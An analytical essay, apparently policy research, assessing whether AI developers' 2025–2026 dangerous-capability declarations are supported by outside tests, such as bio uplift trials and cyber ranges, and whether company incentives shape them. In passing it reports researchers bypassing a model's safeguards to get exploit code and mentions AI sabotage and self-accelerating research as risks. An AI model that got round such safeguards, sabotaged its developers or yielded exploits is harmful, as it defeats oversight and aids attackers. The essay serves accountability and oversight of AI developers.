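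A trial also measures an average, while a threshold could matter because of a few people. If a model greatly helped one user in 50, a group of 77 would contain one or two such people, and their success would barely change the group's completion rate. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent saw the most potential in users with some laboratory experience, but Active Site excluded people with much of it. However, half of its participants studied biological sciences, so they were not far from the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's definition.

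The participants also had less time than an attacker might. Their 39 sessions total 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while the attackers Anthropic imagines have up to a year. In other ways the trial was easier than an attack, because the participants didn't have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. It is unclear whether this biases the measured uplift upward or downward. AI seems to help more with written work, which makes up most of planning and acquisition, but an attacker who can't get equipment or a suitable pathogen gains little from help with the later steps.

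Nobody in the trial made anything dangerous, so how far its result extends to catastrophic weapons is largely a matter of judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would imply if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, even a very large effect in the laboratory would produce a much smaller proportional increase in the harm that the thresholds are meant to prevent. Their estimates deserve some caution, because similar forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share.

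Laboratory results can also be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models. Such a trial can show whether a 2025 declaration was correct, but it is little help in predicting later declarations.

### Cybersecurity before Mythos

The earliest large trial in cybersecurity tested models that no developer had declared to have reached a capability level in that field. The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run the trial between September 2025 and January 2026, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The researchers gave half of the 157 participants access to models including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and set them three complete attacks to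 carry out.

Overall, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Safeguards probably reduced the benefit, because half of the people with access to AI had requests refused.

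The trial did not find that these models let novices carry out whole attacks, which modestly supports the developers' silence.

The AI Security Institute tests whether models can find and carry out attacks on simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average.

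The institute had already tried the same range with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, both of which OpenAI treated as High. Neither finished it or averaged more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16. The range, The Last Ones, is weakly defended, and nobody tries to stop the intruder. A model that cannot get through it probably can't automate attacks on the *reasonably well-defended* targets in OpenAI's definition of High, although it might still qualify by finding and exploiting flaws. Performance also kept rising up to the institute's limit on computing, so a better-funded attacker might have got further. On balance, these results are mild evidence that the first models OpenAI treated as High did not have the capability, which fits OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence.

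Evidence supporting the precaution soon followed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's next model, finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4.

### Was the restriction of Mythos justified?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It said that the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This was a decision about access, not a declaration that the model had reached a level in a safety framework, but people may suspect exaggeration here too.

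Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and separated the two skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These results support Anthropic's claim about exploitation.

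Epoch gives two reasons why some observers had thought the two models were equal. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks in use were nearly saturated, which hid the difference. The institute's results also depended on the version tested. It first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. The stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

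The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is more ambiguous. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, had already used other AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding vulnerabilities, as its predecessors were, and that its clearer advantages are in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

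Epoch's index isn't wholly independent of the companies. It includes scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for their own models, and one of the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead was Anthropic's own. But the institute's ranges also contributed a good deal to that lead, and their results agree.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Three months after OpenAI's confirmed declaration on GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute published the best outside test of any declaration so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports results on a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High but below Critical, never solved it.

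The comparison with Sol makes this result informative. Only the model that OpenAI had declared Critical passed, which is consistent with the declaration. If both models had passed, the test would have been too easy to be evidence about the Critical threshold, and if both had failed, the result would have cast some doubt on OpenAI's declaration.

The test still doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra meets all of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which is about hardened systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The testers had also disabled the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability but doesn't show much about what a member of the public could do with it. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest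 took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The head start makes that less impressive, but it can't easily explain the difference from Sol unless only the Astra models had it.

### Capabilities that nobody declared

Outside evidence can also reveal a miss, where a model has a dangerous capability that its developer never declared. The most obvious candidate in biology is o3, though the case is weak. It outperformed nearly all the virologists on questions in their own fields while OpenAI placed it below High. If the virology test measures what matters, OpenAI was late when it first applied the High safeguards, to ChatGPT agent, three months later. But participants in the Active Site trial had o3 from the first day, and it did not visibly help them finish.

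Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a better candidate in cybersecurity. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes it as a notable jump in cyber capability. On The Last Ones, it did at least as well as the two models that OpenAI was treating as High. Anthropic made no matching declaration because its policy at the time tied safeguards to thresholds for weapons and AI research and had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Opus 4.6 may well have been below OpenAI's High threshold, but the two OpenAI models may have been too. The comparison shows that two companies can have models of similar ability when only one has made a declaration. A forecaster who inferred from the declarations that OpenAI was ahead in cybersecurity that month would have been misled.

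Some developers declared nothing, apparently because they had not tested their models. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested any model for biological risk, so the lack of a declaration from those companies was not evidence that their models were safe. Ho and Berg also thought that OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody had run Anthropic's uplift trial on it, so there was no way to tell whether the two companies made different decisions because their models differed.

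Misses should become more likely as models improve faster than outsiders can test them. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

### Which declarations have outside support?

No outside test has flatly contradicted a declaration. This supports the declarations less than it might seem to, because a company that says it cannot rule out a capability is wrong only if its evidence was good enough to rule it out. The table covers the capability behind each declaration.

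| Declaration or decision | Closest outside evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, cannot rule out CBRN-3 | Active Site trial, with Opus 4 among several models | Leans against the capability |
| ChatGPT agent, treated as High in biology | The same trial, with o3 but not the agent itself | Leans against it, indirectly |
| GPT-5.6 models, treated as High in biology | No laboratory trial | Untested |
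| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN designation later withdrawn | No laboratory trial | Untested, as is the withdrawal |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, treated as High in cybersecurity | The Last Ones, which neither finished | Leans mildly against it |
| Mythos Preview, restricted for its cyber capabilities | Epoch AI's review and the institute's ranges | Corroborated for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them |
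| GPT-5.6 Sol, below Critical in cybersecurity | Zero Energy, never solved | Corroborated |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Zero Energy, solved in every completed run | Largely corroborated |

Independent tests give the most support to the one confirmed declaration in the table and the least to the early precautionary ones. This is partly because cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones. The institute can rerun a cyber range on each new model, and a model that breaks into a simulated network has done much of what the threshold describes. A biological trial takes months and must stop well short of making a weapon.

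Outsiders know even less about the chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards that some of these levels also cover. The AI Security Institute tests models on chemistry, but its trends report doesn't name the models.

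## Do developers time their declarations?

Developers make most of their declarations on the day they launch a product. Their safety frameworks usually require safeguards before release, so a sincere developer would also declare at launch, just as one seeking publicity would. A better test is whether a company's decisions followed its evidence or its interests. So far, there are stronger signs of pressure to withhold declarations at the highest levels than of declarations made for publicity.

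### What a developer gains and loses

A declaration can both give a company a reputation for caution and draw attention to a powerful model. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that a person could try to "synthesize something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Kaplan and also reports the official announcement, which was more guarded. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her complaint is about the company's general reputation, so it doesn't show that any particular declaration was marketing.

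Declaring may also give a company some legal protection. If somebody later uses a model in an attack, a developer that had applied its strongest safeguards is in a better position than one that had seen no need for them. And once a company has built the safeguards, extending them to another model takes little extra work.

Building and running the filters is expensive, and not only because of the extra computing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff also had to fit the filters into production systems, deal with customers whose requests were blocked by mistake, rule on exemptions, and make sure that other companies serving Claude ran the same filters. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked many more harmless cybersecurity requests than in any earlier launch. It also began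 keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A competitor that makes no declaration can avoid most of this work and expense and attract customers annoyed by the safeguards.

### Did Anthropic's warnings bring on the export order?

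A developer that advertises its models as dangerous may also attract government restrictions. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

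As far as outsiders know, no declared capability level prompted the order. The department's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from the company the order restricted, and the government may have had other reasons.

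Anthropic's earlier warnings could still have mattered, because a bypass of a model's safeguards is alarming only if people believe the model is dangerous without them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company describing its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. Others saw the government's action as political punishment. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

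The order did not cover Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. That fits Girnus's explanation slightly better than the idea that the government was punishing Anthropic, but a government that wanted to hurt Anthropic would also have chosen its newest models. Whatever the motive, other developers could see that a model with a reputation for being dangerous might be taken off the market for nearly three weeks because of a flaw its maker considered minor.

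### The policy revision of 14 May 2025

Anthropic revised its policy eight days before it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, making the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. The standard is meant to protect a model's weights from most thieves, including employees. Before the revision, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote also excluded any employee who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. Anthropic still had to guard against employees without that access.

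Critics pointed out that Anthropic had not said how many employees this covered, and that they might make up a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against those employees may not be secure against criminals either. The critics' most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it could not meet the original one.

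If Anthropic had failed to meet the standard, its policy would have required interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measures worked, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until Anthropic's security was good enough.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". In the changelog to its later policy, Anthropic argues that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way of getting round the safeguards) is more likely to cause than theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at AI R&D-4 is mostly sabotage by the AI itself. The critics replied that somebody might steal a model for its commercial value and it could then spread to people who wanted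 weapons. In the changelog, Anthropic defends the new standard but doesn't address whether it had met the old one.

Karnofsky later said that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security required, and that some believed even technically skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had. Anthropic therefore probably couldn't have met the old standard on this stricter reading, but this doesn't establish that its leaders had ever read it that way.

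The dates alone are weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic revises its policy often, about once every 140 days. If revisions fell at random, there would be a 6 per cent chance of one taking effect in the eight days before a given release. But this revision relaxed the standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time, so pure coincidence is hard to believe. Preparing for ASL-3 may have forced the company to clarify an ambiguous rule, or the company may have found that it would fail and changed the rule. Either way, the revision would have come in May with the same wording. An audit from before 14 May could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether Anthropic's security met the old standard.

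Anthropic had removed another obstacle on 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of the higher level. It dropped the promise about tests, saying that capability thresholds don't naturally come grouped in levels. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy did not include the promised warning tests.

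The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, pointing out that its board must approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. This requirement makes a hasty change harder but leaves the decision inside the company.

Both revisions weakened Anthropic's commitments and made it easier to declare ASL-3. If activating ASL-3 had meant deleting weights or pausing training, the people who assessed Opus 4 would have had a strong reason to find it safely below the threshold. A forecaster who learned of the revisions in mid-May should have raised their probability that Anthropic would activate ASL-3 soon, whatever they thought of its motives.

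### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor acted recklessly. Anthropic's 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund describe how the company broadened it in October 2024 to say that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

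OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

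These clauses change the safeguards that a capability level requires, but they don't affect whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI could therefore declare a model High and apply weaker safeguards than the framework prescribed when forecasters made their predictions. A question about the safeguards would then resolve differently from one about the level. The clauses also make it less burdensome to declare second, because a company can point to a rival that has already released a similar model with fewer precautions.

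In its rewritten policy of February 2026, Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, but it reorganised the policy around that possibility. It now promises to delay development in two cases. The first is when it has a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. If a competitor adopts one better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

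### What the dropped pause pledge changed

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to stop training or releasing models that needed safeguards it did not have. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old pledge attached extremely demanding requirements to some declarations. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were generally understood to require protecting a model's weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years.

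He felt that Anthropic was under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities described in the thresholds, though he doesn't think it made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for his own rewrite of the policy, so he had a reason to stress the old version's faults. But admitting to this pressure also embarrasses the company, which makes the admission more believable than his assurance that the pressure had no effect.

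Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare, but they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. If its leaders privately expected to rewrite the policy or use the competitor clause, declaring would have had milder consequences for them than a multi-year pause, but it would still have meant publicly breaking a well-known promise.

The new policy requires much less. If a model can help produce novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and share its analysis of the threats with policymakers. If a model can dramatically accelerate research, the company will pursue ambitious security projects, monitor its internal AI development more closely, and publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. These tasks take money and staff, but the company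 can keep training and selling models while it does them.

C in the earlier model has fallen, so forecasters should expect more declarations at the higher levels, each somewhat weaker as evidence, and can put more trust in Anthropic's denials. The exception is a model that puts Anthropic clearly ahead in automated research, because the company has promised to delay in that case. Anthropic would have less to lose by declaring that threshold after a competitor had caught up.

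The rewrite took effect two weeks after Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, and critics could reasonably ask whether the company changed the rules because its models were getting close to the threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it wasn't a reaction to that one model. But he also says the company didn't wait until the last possible moment because that moment "could be relatively soon". By his own account, the approaching thresholds did influence the timing, though he presents this as a reason to be open about the change early.

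### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

A declaration can also create legal obligations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend), and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and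 said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It is unclear whether the attorney general acted on the complaint.

The complaint depended on OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High. If OpenAI had placed it just below the threshold, the Midas Project would have had to show that this judgement was misleading, which is much harder for an outsider. The law thus gives a developer some reason to withhold a borderline declaration, or delay it until every safeguard in its framework is ready, though it also makes a knowingly false denial riskier.

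### When a declaration is credible

An expensive action can reveal what somebody knows, but only under certain conditions, which Michael Spence set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The paper considers employers who can't observe how productive applicants are. Suppose that productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and that a unit of education costs productive workers 0.5 and others 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Productive workers gain by spending 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1. The others would have to spend 1.5, so they don't. Education then identifies the productive workers even if it teaches them nothing. If it cost both groups the same, it would reveal nothing about productivity, however expensive it was.

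Statements can be informative too, even when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such "cheap talk" can convey information when the speaker and listener want similar things, but less precisely as their interests diverge. In its standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener wants to act on its exact value. If the speaker wants the listener to act as though the number were 0.1 higher, the most they can credibly communicate is whether it is above or below 0.3, and "above" covers 70 per cent of cases. If that gap is 0.25 or more, the listener should ignore what the speaker says.

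A declaration usually combines a statement, which costs almost nothing, with expensive safeguards. The safeguards cost roughly the same whether or not the model is dangerous, so by Spence's reasoning their expense doesn't directly show that it is. But unless the developer is buying publicity, the expense is good evidence that it believes the risk is real, because only a developer who believes this expects the safeguards to prevent any harm. How likely that belief is to be right depends on the quality of the developer's tests.

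A developer's statement is more credible when it goes against the developer's interests. A company that wants attention for a powerful model is more believable when it says the model is below a threshold, while one that would have to pause is more believable when it says the model is above it. If the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's example wanted to understate the number by 0.1, they would say "high" only above 0.7. Outside tests also discourage false claims, which makes developers' statements about cybersecurity somewhat more credible than those about biology, where a contradictory result might take a year to arrive.

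### Precaution, promotion or delay?

If developers declare out of precaution, their declarations should differ from those of developers who want publicity or who are putting off the consequences.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Soon after worrying evidence, even when inconvenient | Hedged, and corrected if later tests are reassuring | Costly and aimed at the danger |
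| Promotion | When attention is most valuable, whatever the tests found | Stresses the model's power and plays down doubt | As light as possible, or exclusive in a way that adds prestige |
| Delay | After the safeguards are ready, a rival has moved or a rule has been relaxed | "Below the threshold", on increasingly subjective grounds | Complete on the day of the declaration |

All three explanations are compatible with declaring at launch, so a launch date doesn't help to choose between them. A date that merely falls near some other event doesn't help either, because a large company nearly always has a deal or a product pending. Anthropic, for example, filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in the same month that it released Fable 5. A decision that changed without a change in the test results, or long after one, would be better evidence of timing. Internal records of when the company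 reached its conclusion would be better still.

The Opus 4 declaration mostly fits the precaution explanation. Anthropic hedged its announcement heavily and adopted substantial safeguards, and it had new evidence, since Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 in the uplift trial. The safeguards were ready on the day, as we would expect if Anthropic had delayed the declaration until they were in place. But Anthropic had started work on them in anticipation of stronger models, as a cautious company would also do.

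ChatGPT agent is a better candidate for a delayed declaration. OpenAI treated it as High, but three months earlier had placed o3 below High, even though the two scored about the same on most of OpenAI's biological tests. Something other than those scores must have influenced the decision, perhaps the agent's better results on literature searches or a greater readiness at OpenAI to apply the safeguards. But OpenAI had announced in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach High, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to avoid the designation.

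Astra is the clearest case of precaution. OpenAI made its precautionary declaration the day after it reached its conclusion, before the model was on sale, and paused some of its own work on the model. A desire for publicity alone could explain the announcement, but not the pause. Google DeepMind's treatment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think doesn't look like promotion either, because the company withdrew the model's biological designation after further analysis but kept the safeguards.

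Promotion is harder to rule out as a motive in the case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Scarcity attracts attention, and the company emphasised how powerful the model was. But outside tests supported its claim about the model's ability to exploit software flaws, and the restriction meant giving up wider sales. Anthropic probably welcomed the publicity, but it had a sound reason to restrict the model anyway.

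Delay is most plausible where Anthropic denied that a model had reached a level. While the old policy was still in force, it ruled out both AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 for Opus 4.6, each with less confidence than it would have liked. It would have gained little by denying that the model had reached AI R&D-4. That level would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. CBRN-4 could have meant a long pause, so forecasters should discount that denial more heavily.

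## What does Anthropic's 2026 determination on automated AI research show?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its own policy. Nine months earlier it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the level it used at the time. The November statement is a confirmed declaration in form because Anthropic reported a conclusion, whereas in 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. But Anthropic based the conclusion on models it expected to have in the future. Five days before the statement, METR had published its own answer to almost the same question after studying it at the company for eleven weeks. Outsiders can therefore compare two assessments that draw on much of the same evidence.

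### What counts as meeting the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would conclude this had happened if it came to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, automation plausibly accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

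Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, a developer ordinarily triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would achieve an 81-fold gain in a year. If its computing power still only triples, its algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

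Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. She thinks Anthropic would need a gain of about ten times today, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. Such self-reports are unreliable, but they are large enough to be compatible with a doubling of overall progress, for which doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

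Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Its earlier baseline, in February 2026, was AI progress between 2018 and 2024.

Because of the words "or expect", Anthropic's expectation of a doubling can be enough to meet the research threshold by the second route, provided the other conditions hold. A sincere declaration that the threshold has been met can therefore be correct even if the doubling never happens. CBRN-3 is different because it depends on whether a model gives significant help with a biological weapon, whatever Anthropic thinks.

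### Denials from February to August

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence but faulted the argument, partly because Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a no. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic's declaration in November was about that kind of acceleration.

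Even a clear acceleration would not meet the threshold if people had caused it. Anthropic interviewed those involved in developing Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's admission that this was its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders could see that the model was a large improvement, but they had to trust Anthropic about the cause.

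Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased model called Model 2. The public version describes the help from AI as significant but puts the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of those in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detected increases in capability, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

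Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

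METR was right about that. Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower than 1.97, but "less than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and a forecaster estimating how soon Anthropic would declare the threshold met would have given very different answers for those two figures.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

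### Three versions of the filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, is dated 26 October. The company amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions and found that Anthropic had rewritten its statements to investors about acceleration in both amendments.

| Date | Document | Position |
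|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI is accelerating research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has happened before, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress is about twice as fast as before, and a crossing by 15 July is plausible |
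| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It didn't say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them and when. It was still assessing the data and considering the implications, and it promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had published an announcement and a long report when it activated ASL-3 in 2025, but anyone following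 this threshold had to compare drafts of a prospectus.

The system card and the second amendment, which are a day apart, can both be right even though they look contradictory. In the card, Anthropic assessed one model, Mythos 5.2, and wrote that it did not seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. In the amendment, Anthropic assessed the company's rate of progress, including progress it had yet to make.

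It is hard to tell whether a safety finding in a prospectus is sincere, because a company can get into legal trouble for leaving out a known risk and so has reason to mention anything that might turn out to be one. The determination may also have appealed to some investors, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original filing as presenting AI that improves itself as the company's core business plan. Both motives existed before November, so neither explains why "may imminently meet" became "met" within eight days.

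METR's findings might explain it. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's reports, so it must have seen the text before publication. Once METR had written publicly that the company might have crossed the threshold in July, the phrase "may imminently meet" would have looked out of date. But Anthropic may equally have reached its conclusion from its own forecasts, and it is unclear which came first.

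### What METR saw and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

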